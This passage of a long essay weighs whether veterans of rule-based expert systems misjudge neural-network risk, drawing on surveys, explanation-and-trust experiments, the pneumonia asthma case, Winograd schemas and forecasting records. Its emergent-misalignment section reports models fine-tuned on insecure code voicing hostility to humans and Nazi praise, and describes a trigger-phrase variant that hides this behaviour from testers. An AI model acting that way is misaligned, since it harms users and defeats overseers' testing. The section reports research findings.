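All these surveys are also older than the AI systems that people now use. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but was still promising its results in late 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models and still compared their answers with those researchers gave in 2023. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports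 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems.

### Do older scientists resist new theories?

The carry-over claim resembles an older idea about science in general. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If this were generally true, the carry-over claim would be more believable even before anyone surveyed veterans.

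David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark in 1978, using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution. Scientists who still rejected the theory ten years after *On the Origin of Species* were older on average than those who had accepted it. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and many older scientists changed their minds.

In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published findings closer to Planck's view. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, that scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leaders of a field while those leaders were alive.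 The study did not test whether the leaders had misjudged the new ideas. Their prominence, and their allies' control over what the field valued, could have been enough to keep others out.

Together, these studies give the carry-over claim only weak support. Age seems to have a modest effect on which ideas scientists accept, and senior scientists may hold back new ideas through their influence rather than through errors of judgment. Symbolic AI researchers no longer have much of that influence over neural-network research. Accepting a theory is also different from judging a danger, since nearly all veterans now accept that neural networks work but many disagree about whether they are safe.

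### A survey that would test the claim

Current authors include too few veterans, so a better survey would begin with old conference proceedings. Those of AAAI and IJCAI from the 1980s list thousands of people who worked on rules, logic and planning. The early proceedings of NeurIPS, which began in 1987, list neural-network researchers of about the same age. Younger engineers who maintain business-rule systems would form a third group. The organizers would also need to find people who built expert systems for companies and never published, perhaps through former employers and professional societies.

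If about 36% of people hold a given view, a survey needs roughly 360 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, that means about 2,400 invitations per group. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,450 respondents per group, which is probably more veterans than anyone could now persuade to answer.

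Background questions should cover the size and upkeep of the expert systems respondents built, and how closely respondents work with neural networks today. Analysts can then separate the effect of early training from the effect of distance from the technology, in MacKenzie's sense. These questions should come at the end of the questionnaire, so they don't remind veterans of their loyalties before they answer the rest.

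Survey designers should ask separately about opacity, unprogrammed behaviour, unintended goals and how capable respondents expect AI to become. They should also describe a concrete failure, such as the CoinRun agent's, and ask respondents where they would look for the fault. Those who kept the habits of rule-based programming would want to check the reward code again, while others would ask what else had always been true in the training levels. These answers would reveal more about how respondents think than their estimates of the probability of extinction, and wouldn't depend on how optimistic they were.

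The survey should also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, and its designers should state in advance which version of the carry-over claim they are testing.

AI Impacts could start without a new survey, because it already has thousands of answers about risk from people who also reported which area of AI they had worked in longest. It could compare long-serving specialists in planning or knowledge representation with equally long-serving specialists in neural networks. The comparison would involve few people and have a wide margin of error, but it would be the first direct comparison of the two traditions' views on risk.

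## Experiments on background, explanations and trust

The experiments described here test parts of the carry-over claim separately: whether a technical education changes how people read an AI system's explanations, whether seeing inside a model makes people trust it too much, and whether a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one. None of them compares veterans of expert systems with people who trained on neural networks. The participants were mostly students, online workers and data scientists, and the AI systems they judged were tiny compared with frontier models, the most capable of their day.

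### AI students and laypeople watch the same robots

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing about AI affects how people respond to its explanations. It compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. All were adults aged 25 or under. They imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in everyday English, another only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers without labels.

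The numbers were Q-values, which some reinforcement-learning programs use to choose a move. Each Q-value estimates how much future reward a move will lead to, and the program picks the move with the highest value. Q-values don't explain the choice, because the program keeps no record of how it arrived at them.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved another chance after failing. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they differed on the other two. The AI students had 2.15 times the laypeople's odds of ranking the number robot higher, and the laypeople had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher.

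Both groups read too much into the numbers. Some laypeople took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The students found the number robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but rated it as more intelligent, and many believed they could use its numbers to find and repair faults. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." A few students used what their course had taught them to work out that the robot was choosing the move with the highest number, but they couldn't have learned from the numbers why a bad move scored highly.

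These students treated a display of internal values as a diagnosis, much as an engineer might treat a rule trace. They were too young to have worked on expert systems in the 1980s, and their course covered reinforcement learning. If expert-system veterans have the same habit, it may come from engineering in general.

The study did not assign people to groups at random, so the students may have liked numbers before they studied AI. Ehsan and colleagues also measured impressions, so no ranking was right or wrong. They did not ask participants what might go wrong with a robot or how likely it was. A veteran judging a frontier model has decades more experience than these students and a much harder question to answer.

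### When people can see inside the model

The claim that experience with rule-based expert systems leads people to understate the risks of neural networks assumes that working with readable systems makes people overconfident. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the features and the predicted price. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

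The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked for ordinary flats but badly mispriced unusual ones. For a 350-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $1.05 million for the bathrooms and only $350,000 for the floor area. Anyone who could see these amounts had the information needed to spot the problem.

In the first experiment, people who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But when the model overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, people who could see inside a model corrected its price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment had the same result with prices closer to the US average. In the third, participants estimated the prices of all the flats themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The effect returned in the fourth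 experiment, but a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms removed it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. The third and fourth experiments support this explanation, because in both something made people look at the flat. The effect also depended on how odd the flat was. For a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people moved from the model's price.

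People who saw only the predicted price were better at catching the error than those who could also see the model, so a visible mechanism can make people less watchful, even when it is simple enough to check by hand. MYCIN's users may have faced the same danger. But the carry-over claim is about what happens when someone moves from readable models to unreadable ones. To test it, researchers would have to let some participants work with the visible model first, switch everyone to a hidden one, and see whether those who started with the visible one trusted the hidden one more. None of the four experiments did this. The participants were also laypeople who spent less than an hour with one small model, whereas a veteran of expert systems spent years with systems that sometimes broke.

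### Data scientists and their tools

Data scientists are closer to the people in the carry-over claim, since they build and check models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a set of census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools that chart how each feature affects a model's predictions.

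The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average. The charts then showed a jump in the model's predictions at exactly that age. Only 4 of the 11 identified the problem. Just one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same kind of job.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favor deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. Some did so when the researchers had altered the explanations to make them nonsensical, though this was less common among more experienced data scientists. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. The observation of 11 people had no comparison group working without a tool, so it can't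 show that the tools caused anyone to miss a fault.

In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to work with or without interpretability tools and asked them questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage more careful thought, also led to inaccurate answers and took more mental effort.

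The researchers explain this by arguing that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and someone asks what change would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But this passenger was travelling first class, and the prediction would stay the same. People can easily reach the wrong answer from a chart of the effect of age.

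Prior experience with machine learning or interpretability did not protect people in this experiment, although it had seemed to help in the earlier survey. Accurate answers were associated with lower confidence and more scepticism. These comparisons were exploratory, and people who were struggling may have worked more carefully.

People who worked with learned models every day also accepted readable charts too quickly, so both studies are evidence against a simple contrast between overconfident veterans of rule-based systems and careful machine learning specialists. However, the participants were judging models of census records and similar tables, which can be explained in a chart with one line per feature. No equivalent chart exists for a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights. The studies also measured only experience with machine learning and did not record whether participants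 had built a rule-based system.

### Rules as explanations

A few experiments have used explanations that look like the output of an expert system. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020), people without diabetes imagined having it and received advice from a fictitious program on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, such as one giving the temperature above which the advice would have been different. A third saw two similar past cases, one for each kind of advice.

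The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the program. After 18 practice cases, they predicted its advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also rated their own understanding of the program higher than people without explanations did. Across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how well people predicted the advice.

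The second experiment, with 45 new participants, tested whether explanations persuade. This time the program was right in only two-thirds of cases, and participants learned during practice that it made mistakes. These came from rules with slightly wrong thresholds. For example, temperatures above 26 °C were a reason to take more insulin, but the program counted heat only above 31 °C. The rule on the screen accurately described what the program did even when the advice was wrong.

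People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. If the number of correct decisions didn't change, half of the additional advice they followed must have been wrong, because each piece of good advice they would otherwise have rejected added a correct decision and each piece of bad advice removed one.

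The evidence for this result is weaker for rules than for past cases. The difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant (p = 0.049) even after the researchers excluded a participant in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion changed the result of the analysis. The effect of past cases was much clearer (p < 0.001).

Past cases were also more persuasive than rules in an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and others, which Cau and Spano (2025) describe in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. When the AI was highly confident but wrong, people relied on it more if it offered similar past cases than if it offered rules. If rules were especially misleading, they should have misled people more than past cases did in at least one of these comparisons.

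Cau and Spano's own experiment suggests that explanations can also help. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation, including rules. Only counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the AI to change its advice, improved accuracy. They made people rely on the AI more when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand. The rules in the insulin experiments contained a similar statement but did not improve decisions. In both studies, how well people felt they understood an explanation did not reliably indicate how useful it was.

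Other kinds of explanation also raise trust in wrong advice. Researchers often call this the "white box paradox", as *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) notes. The largest study described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) had more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, and they did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's confidence score. But the paper also cites a survey that found such studies often have inconsistent results, mainly because researchers measure trust and understanding differently.

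Almost none of these participants can have used an expert system, yet a plausible reason persuaded many of them. Veterans of expert systems might be more easily persuaded, because the traces they once read were exact records, or less easily, because they know that an exact record can describe a bad rule. An experiment could settle this by showing veterans and neural-network researchers the same wrong answers from a language model, each with a convincing chain of thought. The insulin task was much simpler, with nine factors and only two possible kinds of advice.

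### When a familiar method gets in the way

Psychologists have studied a more general form of the carry-over claim since the 1940s. In the Einstellung effect (from a German word for "attitude" or "setting"), a method that worked before keeps people from noticing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Given jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, how can someone measure out 100? The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice:

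127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Participants solved several puzzles that all needed this formula. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20 units. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most of them still used the long formula, while people who had not practised it usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula gives 42 and fails. Many of the practised group could not solve this puzzle, although 28 − 3 gives 25.

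This shows that a few minutes of practice can produce a habit that keeps people from seeing an easy answer. It is weak evidence about experts, who have had years to learn when their methods fail. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments that gave chess players positions with two solutions: a well-known sequence leading to checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one that took three. Many skilled players found the first and missed the second. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations, or some 600 chess rating points, below them. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, experts found the shorter one.

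The players said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at squares relevant to the solution they already had. Like Philip Agre's memoir, this is a reason to doubt veterans who say they have stopped thinking in rules.

The strongest chess players were the least affected. If the same is true of AI, the effect would be easier to find among engineers with moderate experience than among famous veterans. The chess results also suggest that a familiar method does most harm when it still seems to work, and written instructions often do work on language models. Someone who adds "never delete files" to a model's instructions may see the problem disappear in every test, and have no reason to ask whether the model has learned the lesson or will apply it elsewhere. Extending the chess results to AI is a guess, because finding a move on a board with a known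 best answer is very different from estimating the chance of an unfamiliar failure.

Programmers carry assumptions from one technology to another. In a 2020 study, Nischal Shrestha and colleagues examined 450 questions about 18 languages on the programming site Stack Overflow. In 276 of them (61%), the person's difficulty came from a false assumption based on a language they already knew. The 16 professional programmers interviewed for the study described the same problem. The percentage doesn't show how often this happens in general, because people post questions only when they are stuck. All of these programmers were also moving between kinds of hand-written code, where an error message soon exposes a false assumption. A mistaken belief about how a neural network generalizes may go uncorrected for years.

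Research on programmers who take up machine learning has mostly focused on what they find difficult. In 2019, Carrie Cai and Philip Guo surveyed 726 visitors to a machine-learning library's website, and many reported that they lacked the necessary mathematics and concepts. Lacking knowledge is a different problem from interference by existing beliefs. A programmer who has never heard of goal misgeneralization can learn about it from a short explanation, but one who is sure that a correct objective guarantees the right goal has to unlearn that belief first. The survey relied on self-reports, so it could not reveal false beliefs that respondents hadn't noticed.

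People who have never written software can also believe that AI runs on knowledge someone put into it. Pekka Mertala and Janne Fagerlund found this idea among Finnish fifth and sixth graders, some of whom pictured AI as a machine with its intelligence already installed.

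## Decisions and forecasts checked against what happened

The participants in those experiments had little at stake. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project faced a similar choice with much more at stake. They had to decide whether a neural network that nobody could interpret should help doctors choose which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Low-risk patients are often safer at home, where treatment also costs far less, but sending a high-risk patient home can be fatal.

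### The pneumonia network

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. A third model learned if-then rules from the data and rated each rule with a certainty factor, as MYCIN did. Bruce Buchanan, from the MYCIN project, was a co-author.

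Each model predicted which patients would survive, and the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. The network was among the best of the eight models, but their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that they would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show that another model really differed from logistic regression.

The network had a clearer lead on a second set of 2,287 patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on 1,601 of them to predict a broader outcome, including intensive care and severe complications as well as death. When a test patient who had such an outcome is paired with one who did not, a good model gives the first patient the higher risk, while guessing gets half the pairs right.

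| Model | Pairs ranked correctly (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Neural network, improved training method | 863 |
| Neural network, standard training method | 854 |
| Rule learner | 851 |
| Logistic regression, 800 training patients | 829 |
| Logistic regression, 1,601 training patients | 774 |

The best network's lead over the rule learner was too small to be statistically reliable. Logistic regression did worse when trained on more patients, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables, so part of the network's lead over logistic regression may be accidental.

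On one of the datasets, the rule learner also produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But when the researchers asked about the rule at their next meeting, the doctors thought it was probably a real pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

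Suppose 11% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they get intensive care. Without it, 20% of them would die. A model trained on these records will predict a 5% risk for asthma patients, which is correct as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If doctors use the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients they send home will face a 20% risk. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that such a model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

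Rich Caruana had trained the networks as a graduate student. He and his colleagues write that the networks had certainly learned the asthma pattern too, since it was in their training data. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they kept the network out of use because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but people could see the weight responsible and change it.

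Later work on the same records supports the team's suspicion that the data contained several misleading patterns. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on them. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and people can inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana's later list of misleading patterns also included heart disease and an obstructed airway. Nobody tested the original network on patients, so the harm it would have done remains unknown.

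The caution had a price. The network ranked 89 more pairs in 1,000 correctly than logistic regression in the second dataset, and about 20 more in the first. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues also estimated what American hospitals could save by following the network's advice, which would have cut admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6%:

1,256,000 emergency patients × 0.166 × $7,096 per avoided admission ≈ $1.48 billion a year

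This figure compares the network with doctors' actual decisions, so it greatly overstates the loss from choosing a readable model, which could have brought much of the same saving. It also relies on the assumption that the patients the network would have sent home would have done as well there as in hospital. Hospitals had admitted 132 of the 394 test patients in that group, so nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The assumption fails most clearly for asthma patients. The researchers stated it openly and called their results preliminary. By 2015 the loss from choosing a readable model had almost disappeared, because the newer readable model ranked 857 pairs in 1,000 correctly on the first dataset, compared with 843 for logistic regression.

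The case counts against the claim that experience with expert systems leads people to overstate the risks of neural networks, because distrust of an accurate but unreadable model turned out to be reasonable. It is weaker evidence about veterans of symbolic AI, because the project brought together an expert-systems pioneer, neural-network researchers, statisticians and doctors, and Caruana and colleagues do not attribute the decision to any one of them. Symbolic AI's clearest contribution was a rule in plain words, which led people to notice a mistake that several of the models shared.

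### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Forecasts are easier to attribute to a tradition than decisions are. Hector Levesque, a Toronto researcher who worked on representing knowledge in logic, proposed a test of machine understanding in 2011. In one question, the machine must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one.

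In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described a collection of more than 100 pairs of sentences. They expected that a program without understanding could not do well by counting which words tend to occur together, because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical but have opposite answers. They believed a system would need common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else to pass. They thought the most likely way to succeed was still to write such knowledge down in a formal language and reason with it, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

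Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016. The best scored 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge that their builders had written for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. By November 2019, a fine-tuned language model had reached 90.1% on 273 of the original Winograd sentences, compared with about 95% for people.

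Two of the test's three designers later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) with Gary Marcus and others. In it, they admit that the success of language models went against "our expectations and predictions". They write that their mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People use common sense to interpret the trophy sentence, so the designers had concluded that a program would need it too.

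Kocijan and colleagues still considered common sense unsolved, and argued that flaws in the test explained part of the result. In 37 of the 273 sentences, for example, simple word associations give away the answer. A roof is more often "repaired" than a tree is. But a program that got all 37 right this way and guessed the rest would score only about 57%:

(37 + 236/2) / 273 ≈ 0.57

This flaw alone cannot explain a score of 90%. When other researchers also corrected for lax scoring and for answers that may have leaked into the training data, the models' scores dropped significantly.

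Another veteran, Douglas Hofstadter, made a better forecast. In February 2011 he warned Ernest Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. Hofstadter and Levesque both doubted that statistics could produce understanding, but only Levesque and his co-authors expected the test to withstand such techniques. So their error came partly from the design of the test, not only from their general view of learned models.

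### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, and others "by" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In January 2026, he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been a little too optimistic.

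Brooks's forecasts about machines in the physical world look strongest. He had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In mid-2026 he already counted this as correct, because he had seen no robot do even one of these tasks reliably. He also expected driverless taxis to reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the leading service, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

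He did less well at predicting what kind of AI would come next. He had predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he thought the key paper already existed. He counts language models as confirming both claims, since they became famous in 2023 and build on a design published in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. The scoring is also generous, because language models are deep neural networks, so they extended deep learning rather than replacing it.

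The wording of Brooks's predictions favours a sceptic, because a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes too soon. He predicted a permanent colony on Mars no earlier than 2036, for instance, and will be right even if nobody ever goes there. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every new technology would also have a good record in most fields, and would fail badly only where progress was fast. Brooks's "by" dates are a harder test, and he now doubts at least one of them, the date for a city banning human drivers from a large area.

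By late 2026, AI had progressed fastest in areas where many sceptics had expected machines to need explicit knowledge and reasoning. In September, according to a Live Science report that month, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Computers have checked both proofs step by step.

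These results refute the idea that only a system with hand-written knowledge can reason well, but the checking is a success for the symbolic tradition. Lean, the program that checked the Unique Games proof, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules, which is the kind of checking that Alan Bundy's field, automated reasoning, had long aimed for. Mathematicians therefore do not have to trust the neural network that found the proof, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Few decisions about AI risk can be checked this way. For example, no program could have confirmed from the patients' records alone that it was safe to send people with asthma home.

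### Forecasts from people trained on neural networks

Neural-network researchers have also made forecasts that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025, when Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

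In an interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained anything so obvious, so even a future "GPT-5000" would fail. ChatGPT could answer such questions by about the end of that year. LeCun had spent his career on neural networks, but he made nearly the same mistake as the designers of the Winograd schemas, who had also assumed that a machine could not learn everyday physical knowledge from text.

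Forecasters with no stake in either tradition underestimated progress too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by June 2022. The actual best score was about 50%.

### The surprise of emergent misalignment

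All these forecasts concern what AI can do. A better test of judgment about risk came in 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or AI.

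The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Some of its answers contained dangerous advice, praise for Nazis or claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

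The same flawed code did not always have this effect. In one comparison in *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the broad misbehaviour did not appear in that case, nor after training on secure code. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the answers. In another version, the researchers included flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved when a request contained the phrase and seemed normal otherwise, so testers who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

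Before publishing, the team checked whether other researchers would have predicted its results. It gave people a long list of possible experiments and results, including the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The respondents did not know which results were real, so they could not claim afterwards to have expected them. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, describes the survey as evidence of critical gaps in researchers' understanding of alignment.

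A veteran of rule-based systems who expected a change to stay local would have misjudged this result. But researchers who knew that a network uses the same weights for many tasks did not expect it either. The survey did not compare people by training, and most of those who study language models closely learned the subject long after the expert-systems boom. It also collected ratings of surprise, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate how wrong anyone was. The survey still weakens the claim that habits from rule-based systems carry over to judgments about networks, because that claim requires a comparison group that judged the same question better.

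Some later findings would fit a rule-based programmer's expectations. OpenAI researchers traced much of the misbehaviour to a few patterns of activity inside the model, the strongest of which they linked to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. The cause was more specific, and the repair easier, than the spread of the misbehaviour suggested. But the researchers had to look for these patterns after the misbehaviour appeared, and nobody could have found the fault beforehand by reading the model.

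### Safety standards written for code

Individual veterans can change their minds, but the assumptions of hand-coded software can persist in rules that other people must follow. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, first appeared in 2011 and deals with hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they could control the situation. The higher the rating, the stricter the methods the standard recommends for the software.

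Several of these methods assume that someone wrote the program's behaviour down. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most serious hazards, the standard strongly recommends showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if there is an obstacle and the car is moving, then brake", three tests are enough:

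| Obstacle | Moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The first two tests show that movement matters, and the first and third show that the obstacle matters. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians passes this kind of test too easily, because its code does the same arithmetic whatever the network has learned. Processing a single photograph can run nearly every line, so engineers could report almost complete coverage without finding out whether the network can recognize a person at night.

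In 2017 Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki examined how ISO 26262 would apply to car software that included machine learning. They found that many of the standard's methods did not fit, partly because developers of learned components use examples instead of a complete specification. The standard's second edition, published in 2018, still gave no specific guidance for such components.

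In 2017 researchers at Columbia and Lehigh universities adapted a measure from software testing, the share of a program's lines that tests run, to neural networks. Their version, "neuron coverage", is the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and used less natural images. This is one of the few cases in which someone measured the result of applying a specific habit from written code to neural networks. However, the researchers were experts in software testing and security and may not have worked on expert systems.

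Later standards extended ISO 26262 without replacing it. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. Engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or safe, and use analysis and road tests to reduce the number of unknown hazards. UL 4600, from 2020, requires the makers of autonomous vehicles to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and covers training data, the finished model, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use.

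A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why the wider definition matters. An Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each time it did, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. The designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The sensors and computers were working, so a search for broken parts would have missed much of the problem. But part of it lay in assumptions that people had written into the software, which ordinary engineering review could have found.

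Safeguards can fail in the same way. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Brooks describes how, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for help at once that the replies were delayed and waiting cars blocked intersections. The check had worked in smaller outages, but its designers had planned for cars that needed help one at a time.

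### Errors about capability and errors about risk

The forecasts and decisions that can be compared with outcomes are mostly about capability:

| Judgment | Who made it | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pneumonia network is too risky to use | A mixed team that included Buchanan | Risk | Later models support it, but nobody tested the network on patients |
| Programs will need common sense to solve Winograd schemas | Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern | Capability | Wrong |
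| Clever tricks will solve them | Hofstadter | Capability | Right |
| Dates for progress in AI and robotics | Brooks | Capability | Mostly right by his own scoring |
| Deep learning will soon outperform radiologists | Hinton | Capability | Too early |
| Text alone cannot teach basic physical facts | LeCun | Capability | Wrong |
| AI will score about 13% on competition mathematics by mid-2022 | Professional forecasters | Capability | Far too low |
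| Training on insecure code will not make a model broadly hostile | Researchers in Betley's survey | Risk | Wrong |

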